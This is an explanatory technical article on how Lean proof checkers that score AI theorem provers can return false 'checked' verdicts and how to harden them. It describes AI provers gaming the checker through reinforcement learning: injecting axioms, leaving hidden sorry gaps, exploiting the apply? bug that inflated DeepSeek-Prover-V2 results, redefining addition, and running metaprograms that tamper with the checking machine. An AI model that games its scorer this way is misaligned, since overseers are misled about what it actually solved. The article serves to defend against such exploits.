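# Hardening the proof checks that score AI submissions

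## What a "proof checked" verdict covers

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. AI systems now write most of their formal proofs in Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language. Benchmarks, competitions and training runs score these systems automatically. The scorer states a theorem in Lean, the AI system returns a file that is supposed to prove it, and the scorer's software counts the problem as solved if Lean accepts the file. Most benchmark problems import Mathlib, Lean's large community library of formalized mathematics.

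The common view that machine checking guarantees reliable scores is incomplete, according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks. Lean's guarantee applies at a single point between the original problem and the reported score, and errors can enter before or after it.

A small theorem helps to locate that point. The sum of the first n odd numbers equals n²; for n = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. An AI system might submit this file:

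```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_first_n_odds (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ k ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * k + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]
    ring
```

The lines before `by` state the theorem. `Finset.range n` is the set of numbers from 0 to n − 1, so the sum runs over the first n odd numbers. The lines after `by` are tactics, commands that build part of a proof automatically. The `induction` tactic splits the problem into the case n = 0 and the step from n to n + 1. In the zero case the sum is empty, and the simplifier `simp` proves it. In the step case `rw` splits off the last term and substitutes the induction hypothesis, which leaves n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², and `ring` proves this by algebra.

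### From text file to score

Lean processes a file one command at a time, according to the *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of the Lean Language Reference. The parser turns each command into a syntax tree. Macro expansion then replaces shorthand with more basic syntax. For example, the ∑ sign becomes a call to Mathlib's function for finite sums.

The next step is elaboration, in which Lean turns the text that a person or model wrote into fully explicit terms. *Data structures and processes of a proof assistant* (Lewis, 2023), a university lecture, uses the expression 1 + 2 to show how much the two forms differ even for simple input. In the explicit form, the plus sign is a general operation that takes several types as arguments, together with a record, called an instance, that specifies which addition to use. For natural numbers, Lean normally finds the instance for ordinary addition,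 so the meaning of the theorem depends on a choice that nobody typed.

Lean also runs the tactics during elaboration. Each tactic closes the current goal, replaces it with simpler goals, or fails, and Lean records the proof states and error messages. A run without errors up to some line is therefore only partial progress. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a training method in which a complete proof earns the full reward of 1. In a failed attempt, the reward for each tactic depends on whether Lean reported an error there.

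If the tactics close every goal, elaboration produces a fully explicit proof, called a proof term. Lean's logic treats a proposition as a type and a proof as a value of that type. For the odd-number theorem, the term applies the induction principle for natural numbers to a proof for 0 and a function that turns a proof for n into a proof for n + 1. The term contains the lemmas and calculations that `simp` and `ring` found, but not the tactics themselves.

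The proof term goes to the kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof term proves its statement. Lean's developers write that the kernel "does nothing other than check proof terms". *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book for people who want to write their own checker, describes the procedure. For a theorem, the kernel confirms that the name is not already in use and that the statement is a well-formed type with no free variables. It then works out the type of the proof term and tests whether this type is definitionally equal to the statement. Two expressions are definitionally equal when they count as the same under the kernel's rules of computation and unfolding, as 2 + 2 and 4 do.

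Once the kernel accepts the theorem, Lean adds it to the environment, the collection of definitions, theorems and axioms accepted so far. After processing the whole file, Lean writes the new declarations and their proofs to a compiled binary file with the extension .olean. Another file can then import `sum_first_n_odds` without rerunning its tactics.

The score comes from the harness, the scorer's software that runs the checks and reports the result. The harness for *FATE* (2025), a series of algebra benchmarks, first strips the comments from the submission's text, rejects banned keywords and confirms that the problem's original definitions and lemmas all appear, word for word and in the right order. It then runs Lean and looks for errors or for `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A submission that passes both stages counts as correct.

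### What the kernel certifies

Write E for the environment, P for the formal statement and t for the proof term. The kernel's acceptance establishes one thing:

E ⊢ t : P

This means that, given the definitions and axioms in E, the term t is a proof of P. In the example, t proves the equation about `Finset.range n` for every natural number n, where "sum", "+" and "2" have the meanings defined in E. This guarantee is strong because it holds for every n and does not depend on how the AI system found the proof.

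The guarantee does not cover whether P is the theorem the scorer set. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, gave a two-line demonstration in which the file redefines addition for natural numbers as multiplication by supplying its own instance. Lean then accepts a proof of 1 + 0 = 0 and prints the equation in exactly that form. The kernel is correct to accept it, because the equation now means 1 × 0 = 0. The file built without errors, and neither the standard printout of axioms nor a second pass through the kernel exposed the swap.

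A scorer's own statement can also fail to express the intended mathematics. *Visored (2026)*, a paper on a prover that accepts near-ordinary mathematical prose, includes a close relative of the running example from miniF2F, a widely used benchmark of 488 problems. It states that the sum of 2k + 3 for k from 0 to n − 1 equals (n + 1)² − 1, over the natural numbers. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. This does no harm here, since (n + 1)² is never less than 1, but elsewhere it can change the meaning of a problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checkers over 13 released versions of their five benchmarks, which flagged 796 subtractions that might truncate in this way. There are fewer distinct defects than that, because the versions overlap and some warnings are false alarms.

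A proof that the kernel accepts may also rest on unproved assumptions. An axiom is a statement accepted without proof, and the kernel lets a proof cite any axiom in E. If the submitted file declared the odd-number identity as an axiom and cited it, the term would type-check. Lean also records `sorry` as an axiom named `sorryAx`, so an unfinished proof can reach the environment with a warning but no error.

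Finally, the harness has to confirm that the theorem passed the ordinary kernel check. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let the tactic `apply?` report success even though no theorem had passed that check. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. A harness that looked only for error messages would have counted them as solved.

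### The trusted base

The trusted base is all the software and assumptions that must be correct for the verdict to be correct. Designers of proof assistants have long tried to keep it small. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof (1997)* records J Moore's remark that NQTHM, an early theorem prover, was for years longer than all the proofs it had checked, so anyone who wanted to believe those results would have done better to read the proofs than the program.

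Lean checks proofs with a separate kernel. Tactics can be large, badly written or produced by an AI system without becoming part of the trusted base, because they must produce a proof term that the kernel checks. A bug in `ring` would at worst produce a term that the kernel rejects. The kernel leaves out much of what makes Lean convenient. For instance, it does not search for missing arguments, and it does not have to check that recursive definitions terminate, since the elaborator has already translated recursion into a more primitive form.

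The base still includes Lean's logic. Carneiro proved that the type theory of Lean 3, the previous major version, is consistent if standard set theory (ZFC) remains consistent after adding any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, a kind of very large infinite set. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) later cautioned that Lean 4 had added features which that proof does not directly cover, though later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of them. The kernel must also implement the logic correctly, and Lean 4's official kernel has had soundness bugs, which are errors that let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. The base also includes the compiler that built the kernel, the operating system and the hardware.

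The parser and the elaborator are less obvious parts of what a user may have to trust. *Type Checking in Lean 4* distinguishes proofs that a user exports in a plain format for a checker outside Lean from proofs that stay inside the Lean session. A user who relies on the session also trusts the parser, the elaborator and everything else that could have affected the environment. Lean users disagree about what belongs in the trusted base. Rute noted that some include the command that prints a theorem's axioms, while others see it as a convenience that nobody should rely on.

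A submission's choice of tactics can enlarge the trusted base. `native_decide` settles a goal by running compiled code and trusting the result, which adds Lean's whole compiler to that base. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14 (2026)* bans the tactic for that reason, although its proof rests on thousands of separate computations that `native_decide` would have run much faster.

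### Why a submission can run code

Lean has to execute the odd-number proof to check it. Tactics are programs, written mostly in Lean itself, and a submission can define new ones and use them a line later. Code like this, which runs while Lean compiles a file and can create or change declarations, is called a metaprogram. Lean's commands can also perform arbitrary input and output, so a metaprogram can read and write files or start other programs. Imported libraries may contain initialization code that runs before Lean processes the first line of the submission.

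Mathlib uses these powers to define much of its notation and many of its tactics, so a ban on all metaprogramming would shut out legitimate work. But each command also changes the state in which Lean reads the next one, so a file can add syntax, install a new instance of addition or alter the behaviour of a command before the theorem appears. The kernel normally checks each declaration before Lean adds it to the environment, but the Lean Language Reference acknowledges that a metaprogram can add one without that check.

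A Lean file could compromise the machine as well as the environment. In the thread that Rute started, Niels Voss pointed out that a file could carry a virus that modifies the Lean installation so that it always accepts certain proofs. Later checks on that machine could not be trusted, including checks of other people's submissions. Voss recalled a suggestion that people should think of Lean as a proof compiler whose output another program checks.

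### Honest and malicious submissions

What a scorer must guard against depends on who wrote the file. In the *Validating a Lean Proof* chapter of the Lean Language Reference, Lean's developers call a proof attempt honest if it is meant to produce a valid proof. It may contain mistakes or use buggy tactics, but it contains no code meant only to get around the system. Malicious code "goes out of its way to trick or mislead the user", exploits bugs or compromises the system. They put unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in the malicious category.

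They do so by definition, without a separate argument. The case for it comes from how AI provers learn. A prover trained by reinforcement learning receives a reward whenever the checker accepts its output, and it tries an enormous number of outputs. If one is accepted because of a flaw in the checker, training reinforces the trick just as it would a sound method. Rute stressed that random trial is enough for this to happen, without any devious plan by the model. The `apply?` proofs fit this description, since they used an ordinary tactic and no suspicious metaprogram.

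Chris Bailey, replying to Rute, argued that replaying a whole environment for full protection suits the claims of a high-profile paper but takes too long for a training loop or an automatic grader. The Lean developers also reserve their strictest check for high-risk settings, including proof marketplaces, competitions with high rewards and unaligned AI. An ordinary benchmark falls between these cases, because its submissions are malicious by definition but the stakes of any one proof are low. Strict checking is more justified in training, where a single accepted forgery changes what the model does next.

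The developers arrange their checks as a ladder, each rung adding protection to the one below:

1. Editor check marks: two blue ticks beside a theorem show that its statement elaborated and that the kernel accepted a proof of it.
2. Axiom printout: the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which the theorem depends, directly or through its lemmas.
3. lean4checker: this tool replays the declarations stored in .olean files, feeding them through the kernel again outside the session that built them.
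4. Comparator: this tool builds the submission in a sandbox, then checks the exported proof outside it and compares the theorem with the scorer's own statement.

The first three levels of checking depend on some good faith from whoever wrote the code. The blue ticks appear even when a lemma in an imported file ends in `sorry`, and lean4checker relies on nobody having used Lean's flexibility to change what the statement means. Comparator avoids relying on this by requiring a trusted challenge file with the statement to be proved and an untrusted solution file with the submitter's proof.

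Authors who check their own work often stop at the second rung and say so. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness (2026)* verifies nine small graphics-card programs. It names its Lean version, reports no `sorry` and no axiom declarations, and reports running the axiom printout on every theorem. It also proves that its theorems are not vacuous, meaning that their assumptions can all hold at once. This is a careful report for honest work, but a scorer who receives the same claims from an unreviewed AI system still has to establish that the statement is the right one and that nothing interfered with the printout.

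Even the ladder applies only if Lean compiled the theorem. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who announce a proof, therefore asks whether the project's build includes the file that contains the main theorem. The table below pairs each way a false "checked" verdict can arise with the check that addresses it, using the odd-number theorem as the example.

| How a false verdict arises | In the odd-number example | Check that addresses it |
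|---|---|---|
| The build skips the proof | The theorem sits in a file that the project never imports | A build that includes the file |
| The harness takes silence for success | A tactic reports no error, but no theorem enters the environment | Lookup of the named theorem in the compiled result |
| The proof is unfinished | The step case, or a lemma it cites, ends in `sorry` | Axiom audit: list every axiom and reject any not on an approved list |
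| The submission assumes what it should prove | The file declares the identity as an axiom | Axiom audit |
| Compiled code returns a wrong answer | A lemma rests on `native_decide` | Axiom audit that also rejects axioms from compiled code |
| A declaration bypasses the kernel | A metaprogram inserts the theorem directly into the environment | Replay, as in lean4checker |
| The submission proves a different statement | The file changes the meaning of "+" before stating the theorem | Comparison with the challenge file, as in Comparator |
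| Submitted code tampers with the machine | The file alters the Lean installation or the harness's records | Sandboxed build, with the final check outside the sandbox |
| The .olean file is malformed | Invalid data misleads the tool that reads the stored proof | Export of the proof, with validation of the exported format |
| The kernel has a soundness bug | The kernel accepts a term that does not prove the identity | An external checker, a kernel written separately from the official one |
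| The challenge file misstates the problem | The scorer adds the condition n < 0, which no natural number meets | Human review of the statement and its definitions |

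## Finding unfinished proofs and added axioms

Lean users write `sorry` where a proof is still missing, so that they can get on with the rest of a file. The tactic `admit` does the same thing under another name. In the odd-number theorem, someone might move the algebra of the step case into a helper lemma and leave it for later:

```lean
theorem odd_step (n : ℕ) :
    n ^ 2 + (2 * n + 1) = (n + 1) ^ 2 := by
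  sorry
```

Lean fills the gap with the axiom `sorryAx`, which supplies a proof of any proposition, true or false. The proof term for `odd_step` is therefore `sorryAx` applied to the lemma's statement. The kernel accepts this as it accepts any axiom, and Lean prints only the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'". Any later theorem can cite `odd_step` as if somebody had proved it.

Lean also inserts `sorryAx` automatically when it cannot process part of a file. Lean's developer documentation page *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry* calls these placeholders synthetic. The elaborator is supposed to log an error whenever it creates one, so Lean omits the usual `sorry` warning. If code creates a synthetic placeholder without logging an error, the user may see neither the error nor the warning.

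### Three ways to look for a gap

The simplest method is to remove comments from the submitted text and search it for the word `sorry`. This misses the synonym `admit`, which Rute remarked occasionally surprises AI developers. It also misses tactics that insert the placeholder themselves, such as `apply?`, which searches the library for lemmas that fit the current goal. If no lemma closes the goal, `apply?` lists partial suggestions and fills the gap with `sorryAx`. The search also covers only the files that the harness gives it, so if `odd_step` is in an imported file, searching the main file alone finds nothing.

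Reading Lean's messages is better, because a warning about `sorry` depends on the proof term, not on the word that produced it. But Lean attaches the warning only to the declaration that contains the gap, not to the theorems that cite it. According to the Lean Language Reference, building a single module without errors or warnings gives the same assurance as the editor's blue ticks, which do not cover a theorem's dependencies. If a harness compiles only the main file, against an imported file that Lean compiled earlier, it will miss the warning about `odd_step`.

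Lean has also failed to warn about an unfinished proof. Wieser (2025), in *sorry warning not shown when Elab.async is disabled*, reported that Lean warned about only the first of two unfinished theorems in a file when he turned off asynchronous elaboration, the feature that lets Lean work on several proofs in parallel. He suspected that Lean was reusing an unfinished auxiliary lemma from the first theorem. Another user replied that the developers had already fixed a variant of the problem.

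An axiom audit follows citations, so it finds the gap in `odd_step` whichever file the lemma is in. But if Lean never stored the theorem, the audit command reports that no such theorem exists, and a harness that only searches the output for `sorryAx` will miss the problem.

### The axiom audit, step by step

The command `#print axioms` only produces a list, so the scorer still has to decide which axioms to allow. For the odd-number theorem, the whole audit runs as follows:

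1. Look up `sum_first_n_odds` in the environment, and reject the submission if it is not there.
2. Read the theorem's statement and proof term, and note every constant that they mention. These include the induction principle for natural numbers, the lemma `Finset.sum_range_succ`, and whatever lemmas `simp` and `ring` used.
3. Do the same for each of those constants, and for the constants that they mention in turn, visiting each one once.
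4. Record the name of every axiom found on the way.
5. When no unvisited constants remain, compare the recorded names with the approved list and reject the submission if there is any other name.

Write Ax(c) for the set of axioms behind a constant c. Then Ax(c) is the union of Ax(d) over all constants d that appear in the type or body of c, together with c itself if c is an axiom. The submission passes if

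Ax(`sum_first_n_odds`) ⊆ {`propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound`}.

These are the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type known to have one, and `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal once a quotient groups them together. Mathlib uses all three freely, so a typical printout for a clean proof looks like this:

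```text
'sum_first_n_odds' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

The list can be shorter, depending on the lemmas involved. If the proof cites the unfinished `odd_step`, one more name appears:

```text
'sum_first_n_odds' depends on axioms: [propext, sorryAx, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

If the submission instead cites the identity as an axiom of its own, here called `odd_sum_identity`, the text contains no `sorry` and Lean prints no warning, but the audit shows the assumption:

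```text
'sum_first_n_odds' depends on axioms: [odd_sum_identity, propext, Quot.sound]
```

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this axiom injection. A submitter can give an added axiom any name, so the scorer needs a list of approved names rather than forbidden ones. An approved list also stops `native_decide`, which leaves its own axioms in the printout. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) ran SafeVerify, a checker that includes an axiom audit, on the published miniF2F solutions of the AI system Kimina-Prover. SafeVerify rejected 11 that used `native_decide` and passed all the others.

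A prover can exploit an existing axiom instead of adding its own. Rute recalled that Graph2Tac, an earlier AI prover he had worked on, found an axiom equivalent to False that its developers had not checked for. Benchmarks can accidentally allow a similar exploit. They usually state each problem with `sorry` in place of the proof, and if the harness leaves that version in the environment, a submission can "prove" the problem by citing it. The audit catches this because the cited version depends on `sorryAx`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend also preventing it by stating problems with the keyword `proof_wanted`, which checks that a statement is well formed but does not add it to the environment.

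### The `apply?` episode

At the end of April 2025, the company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and reported that it had solved 49 problems on PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from the Putnam mathematics competition for university students. Lean users discussed the release in the forum thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025). George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, called the result a huge improvement and asked DeepSeek for the proofs.

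A day later Wang Jingting, who had been running the smaller 7B version of the model, pointed out that both proofs in an appendix to DeepSeek's paper used `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. One was meant to show that if an n × n matrix has mutually orthogonal rows and every entry is 1 or −1, then any a × b block of 1s in it satisfies ab ≤ n. The proof did not use the orthogonality and left the inequality itself to `apply?`. Marco Dos Santos ran the proof through the Kimina Lean Server, a program for checking proofs in bulk, which classified it as valid only if `sorry` was allowed.

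Users then questioned the miniF2F results. Auguste Poiroux rechecked all the released proofs on Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and at first saw no problem. Pietro Monticone then pointed to one that relied on `apply?`. It was meant to show that n non-negative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least n. Lean 4.9.0 reported no problem with it, while a newer version reported the `sorry`. Another user searched the text of the other released miniF2F solutions and did not find `apply?` in any of them.

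Participants first blamed the program that DeepSeek had used to talk to Lean, or a limit on the number of messages shown in the editor. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the fault to Lean itself. Two things had to go wrong together:

- `apply?` filled the gap with a synthetic placeholder but logged no error, which broke the rule that whoever creates such a placeholder must report it.
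- The proof also contained a universe error. Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and the proof mentioned a level that the theorem's statement did not. In the Putnam proofs, this came from a detour through Mathlib's cardinal numbers.

Lean detected the universe error, but the error message contained the synthetic placeholder, so Lean suppressed it as a consequence of an earlier error that the user must already have seen, although there was no earlier message. The universe error still stopped elaboration before Lean could send the theorem to the kernel and print the `sorry` warning, so the file produced no error messages, no warnings and no theorem.

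Several standard checks didn't help because they looked for errors in the output, and there was no output. The table shows the results for Zhu's small test file, an apparent proof of False, on Lean 4.9.0. The axiom row follows Rute's explanation in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (2025).

| Check | Result on Lean 4.9.0 |
|---|---|
| Error and warning counters in the editor | Both show zero |
| Project build that treats warnings as failures | Success |
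| lean4checker | Success, probably because the theorem was not among the stored declarations |
| `#print axioms` | Complaint that the theorem does not exist |
| Autograder by Rob Lewis, written for student homework | "Declaration not found in submission" |

Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, classified the fault as a user interface bug rather than a soundness bug, because the theorem never entered the environment and nothing could cite it. She argued that any AI pipeline or autograder should confirm for itself that the declaration it is scoring exists. Rute replied that people would not do this unless Lean provided an easy tool for it. He later noted that, until then, users had believed that only metaprogramming could make a theorem disappear.

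The developers fixed the bug in two parts, which is why accounts of it give different version numbers. Lean 4.13.0 postponed the universe check and let elaboration continue after a failure, so that Lean stored the theorem and printed the warning. This fixed the form that DeepSeek's model used, months before anyone noticed the bad proofs. On 3 May 2025, Zhu found a variant, involving a different kind of declaration, that still produced no message in the latest release at the time. The developers fixed it within days and included the change in Lean 4.20.0.

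The confirmed damage to DeepSeek's claims is small. The three known cases in the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues are one miniF2F proof and two PutnamBench proofs from the 7B model. The miniF2F proof is in the benchmark's validation half, which has 244 problems, so it changes the score there by 0.4 percentage points. InfoQ (2025) carried a harsher assessment by Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research institute Epoch AI, who wrote that the forum discussion suggested the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense". The discussion had established this only for the two proofs in the appendix. But Rute had reason to suspect more, because DeepSeek's paper described the combination of `apply?` and cardinal numbers as common in the 7B model's output. Tsoukalas confirmed on 5 May that he had received the proofs and said checking them would take some time. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists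 a version of SafeVerify adapted to Lean 4.9.0 for checking the model's solutions.

In the miniF2F proof, the step that `apply?` was supposed to prove was also false. Zhu noted in the thread GasStationManager started that it contained the exponent 1/m with whole-number division. This exponent is 0 for m of 2 or more, so the step stated that any list of two or more non-negative numbers has an average of at least 1. A list of zeros is a counterexample, so no library lemma could have filled the gap. GasStationManager had asked two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, to judge the proof without access to Lean. Both singled out the `apply?` line, but neither noticed the division error, and o3 also reported some errors that were not there. Both models judged a different DeepSeek proof to be invalid, although Lean had correctly accepted it.

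#### The same habit a year later

The model still produced unfinished proofs that compiled, even after Lean had changed. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (2026) ran the 7B model on the 659 problems of PutnamBench under Lean 4.15.0. They compared independent attempts at whole proofs with a tree search that first proposes intermediate steps, and they accepted a proof if it compiled and passed a scan for `sorry`. They then appended `#print axioms` to each accepted proof and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`. They ran the same check on two other provers, including Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, and found no proofs that depended on it.

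| Prover and method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| DeepSeek, tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Goedel, tree search | 32 | 26 | 26 |
| DeepSeek, whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek, tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |
| Goedel, tree search | 128 | 36 | 36 |

With 128 attempts and tree search, the audit removed 19 of DeepSeek's 44 solutions and reversed the ranking of the two provers. The PutnamBench figures come from a single run, so the exact counts could change, and Bodla and Yang do not claim that tree search causes the problem. The result also suggests that searching the source text for `sorry` can miss unfinished proofs. Since Lean 4.13.0 the compiler normally prints its `sorry` warning for proofs of this kind, and the Kimina Lean Server had flagged one in May 2025. Bodla and Yang used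 that server too, but they describe their scan as working on the source text, which would explain why it missed proofs that never contain the word.

#### Whether Comparator would have caught it

Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Comparator does not address the `apply?` bug because the bug "operated below the tactic layer". The steps published in the Lean Language Reference suggest that Comparator would catch it, since the exported theorem must match the one in the challenge file. On Lean 4.9.0, the build would have succeeded, but the export would have contained no theorem to match. On Lean 4.13.0 or later, the theorem would have been present but dependent on `sorryAx`, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues themselves say that Comparator allows only a conservative set of axioms. Either way, the submission should fail. This is an inference from the tool's description, not a test result. The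 remark does apply to lean4checker, which replays what it finds and has no list of expected theorems.

### What an axiom audit cannot see

An audit covers only what a stored proof cites, so it misses changed statements, such as the one with redefined addition, and proofs that bypassed the kernel.

The list of axioms may also be wrong. Rute objected that `#print axioms` and the function behind it, `collectAxioms`, are user interface code that may have bugs, so a serious checker should not rely on them. In his recent example, forum users investigating DeepSeek's proofs found that Lean 4.19.0 could print "does not depend on any axioms" for an apparent proof of False that contained `sorry`. Lean 4.18.0 had correctly listed `sorryAx`. The newer version could elaborate proofs in parallel, and it kept separate records of declarations for the user and the kernel. The kernel had rejected the theorem,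 so it appeared only in the user's record, and `collectAxioms` silently skipped anything missing from the kernel's record. The developers soon fixed this.

In the thread that Rute started, Zhu proposed a precise standard for the command. If the printout for a theorem C lists the axioms A₁, …, Aₙ, then the statement

A₁ → … → Aₙ → C

should be provable without any axioms at all. The Lean 4.19.0 printout failed this test badly, since it implied that False was provable from nothing. Lean did print an error when the kernel rejected the theorem, so a harness that also checked for errors was safe. Zhu's worry was that some future bug might suppress that error too, as the `apply?` bug had suppressed a different one.

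Mario Carneiro, who wrote the independent checker Lean4Lean, thought it was a mistake to discourage people from using `collectAxioms`. As far as he could tell, the function was correct for any environment that the kernel would have built, and gave odd results only for malformed ones. He proposed replaying the declarations through the kernel first. SafeVerify likewise replays the submission and then collects the axioms from the rebuilt environment.

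Replay also helps with a more serious problem. Many harnesses append `#print axioms` to the submitted file, as Bodla and Yang did, so the command runs in a session that the submission could already have changed. Niels Voss pointed out that a Lean file can change how `#print axioms` itself behaves. Appending the command is enough to detect the `apply?` habit in a model that writes ordinary proofs, but if a submission contains metaprograms, the scorer has to collect the axioms in a separate process that only reads the stored result.

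### Benchmarks that ship their own axioms

A fixed list of three allowed axioms works only if the problem itself adds no others. Rute noted in May 2025 that some of the 100 combinatorics problems in the CombiBench benchmark used axioms. The automated checker of Ammanamanchi and colleagues found none in the copy they audited a year later, so the right list may depend on the release. The same checker reported 199 findings about axioms in ProverBench, DeepSeek's benchmark of 325 problems. One problem can produce several findings, so the number of affected problems may be lower.

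Their example of such an axiom is the claim that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1. The claim is true, because 1 + a is positive and multiplying both sides by it gives −a > −1 − a, which always holds. But the file contains no proof of it, and Lean would also have accepted a false claim in its place.

A scorer who applies the standard list to such a problem will reject every solution that uses the supplied axiom, including honest ones. The scorer can add the problem's axioms to the approved list for that problem alone, after checking that their names and statements match the challenge file. The supplied axioms may still be false or contradict one another, and a submission could then prove anything from them and pass. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks contain no axioms and state each problem as the definition of a proposition. If a problem does need an assumption,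 the author can make it a hypothesis of the theorem, where readers of the statement will see it.

Mathematicians who formalize a long proof often publish a plan that deliberately leaves many lemmas unproved, marked with `sorry`. Rute wanted a checker that would accept a proof that used those lemmas but reject one that added new gaps. The ordinary printout doesn't distinguish the two, because it lists every gap as `sorryAx`. If the project instead declares each planned lemma as an axiom with its own name, the printout shows which ones a submission used, and `sorryAx` can stay off the approved list.

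## Proofs that trust compiled code: the native_decide dispute

Allowing only the three approved axioms also rules out proofs in which Lean ran a compiled program and trusted its result. Lean users disagree about whether these proofs should be treated like unfinished ones.

The dispute is about theorems that come down to a finite calculation. The file below defines the sum of the first n odd numbers as a small program and checks the identity from the running example in ten cases:

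```lean
def sumOdds : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => sumOdds n + (2 * n + 1)

theorem small_cases : ∀ n < 10, sumOdds n = n ^ 2 := by
  decide
```

The induction proof already covers every n, so this check is unnecessary. For some problems, though, the only known proof is to try every case.

### Who does the calculation

The tactic `decide` works on any proposition for which Lean can find a decision procedure, a program that returns either a proof of the proposition or a proof of its negation. Write d(P) for the procedure's answer as a Boolean value, true or false. Lean's library contains a proved lemma:

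d(P) = true → P

The tactic therefore only has to establish that d(P) = true, which here means making the ten comparisons. The Lean Language Reference describes three ways to do this:

- `decide` evaluates d(P) in the elaborator by unfolding definitions, and the kernel then repeats the evaluation.
- `decide +kernel` leaves the evaluation to the kernel, which does it once. The kernel can also unfold definitions that the elaborator's settings keep closed.
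- `native_decide`, also written `decide +native`, compiles d(P), runs the result and adds an axiom that asserts the answer.

| Tactic | What evaluates the ten cases | What the kernel checks | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| `decide` | The elaborator, then the kernel | That its own evaluation ends in `true` | The kernel |
| `decide +kernel` | The kernel | That its own evaluation ends in `true` | The kernel |
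| `native_decide` | Compiled code | That the theorem follows from an axiom asserting the answer | The kernel, the compiler, the runtime and any replacement functions the code calls |

With ten cases the choice hardly matters. But the program starts afresh for each n, so checking every n below N takes 0 + 1 + … + (N − 1) = N(N − 1)/2 recursive steps, which is 45 for N = 10 and almost 50 million for N = 10,000. The kernel speeds up the arithmetic with GMP, a widely used library for large numbers, as Carneiro confirmed in Voss's thread *Trusting native_decide* (2025). But the kernel still has to unfold every function call symbolically. Tomar (2026) found in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* that compiled checkers ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than the kernel on the same kind of work.

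### What native evaluation adds to the trusted base

A proof by `native_decide` relies on the kernel and also on these components:

- the Lean compiler, which turns definitions into executable code
- the runtime, which manages memory and implements basic types such as strings and arrays
- for precompiled checkers, the C compiler that built them
- every replacement function that the code calls.

Lean lets compiled code use replacement functions for speed. The attribute `implemented_by` makes compiled code use a different Lean function from the one the logic defines, and `extern` substitutes a function written in another language, usually C. Lean does not require a proof that the two versions agree for either attribute, but a third, `csimp`, requires a proof that they are equal.

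If the versions disagree on even one input, Lean can prove False. Suppose that f(a) equals b by the logical definition, but the compiled code returns a different value, c. The kernel can prove f(a) = b by evaluating the definition. `native_decide` runs the compiled code, finds that the test "f(a) = c" returns true, and adds an axiom to that effect. Combining the two gives

b = f(a) = c, although b ≠ c.

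This is a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Even a very unusual input a is enough, because whoever writes the proof chooses it.

Such disagreements exist in Lean's own core library. When Voss asked how confident Carneiro was that the core replacements were consistent, Carneiro answered that they definitely were not. His example was input and output. Lean's logic models a program's effects as a function that takes the state of the world as a token, so a proof can reuse an old token to return to an earlier state, but the real implementation ignores the token. Another forum user, cmlsharp (2025), reported that Lean's fast array functions match their public definitions only if no array exceeds a certain size. The documentation guarantees this limit, but nobody can prove it inside Lean.

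The proved equation behind a `csimp` replacement may depend on an added axiom. In March 2025, *Axioms used by csimp are not reported* (Wieser, 2025) showed that the axiom printout for a `native_decide` theorem omitted such an axiom, because the audit did not follow the lemmas that the compiler had used. Morrison suggested barring non-standard axioms from these lemmas, and Wieser thought a warning would be enough. The printout still showed Lean's general compiler axiom, so a check that allowed only three approved axioms would have rejected the theorem.

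Tomar found another gap between definition and code. Lean looks up compiled functions by name and does not check that the library containing them came from the current definitions. Using a toy checker and a library compiled from an earlier version of it, Tomar got Lean to accept a proof of False. He closed the gap in his own project by recording a cryptographic hash of each library and rejecting any result whose hash did not match the final build.

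### The string-slicing bug

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that used only Lean's own library. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* includes a screenshot of Lean 4.33.1 showing blue check marks beside the very short proof. The company had found the underlying bug while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to try out a code review tool.

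The bug was in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, Lean's low-level function for cutting a piece out of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the logical definition returns the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire string. Lean therefore proved the piece empty with its ordinary evaluator and non-empty with native evaluation.

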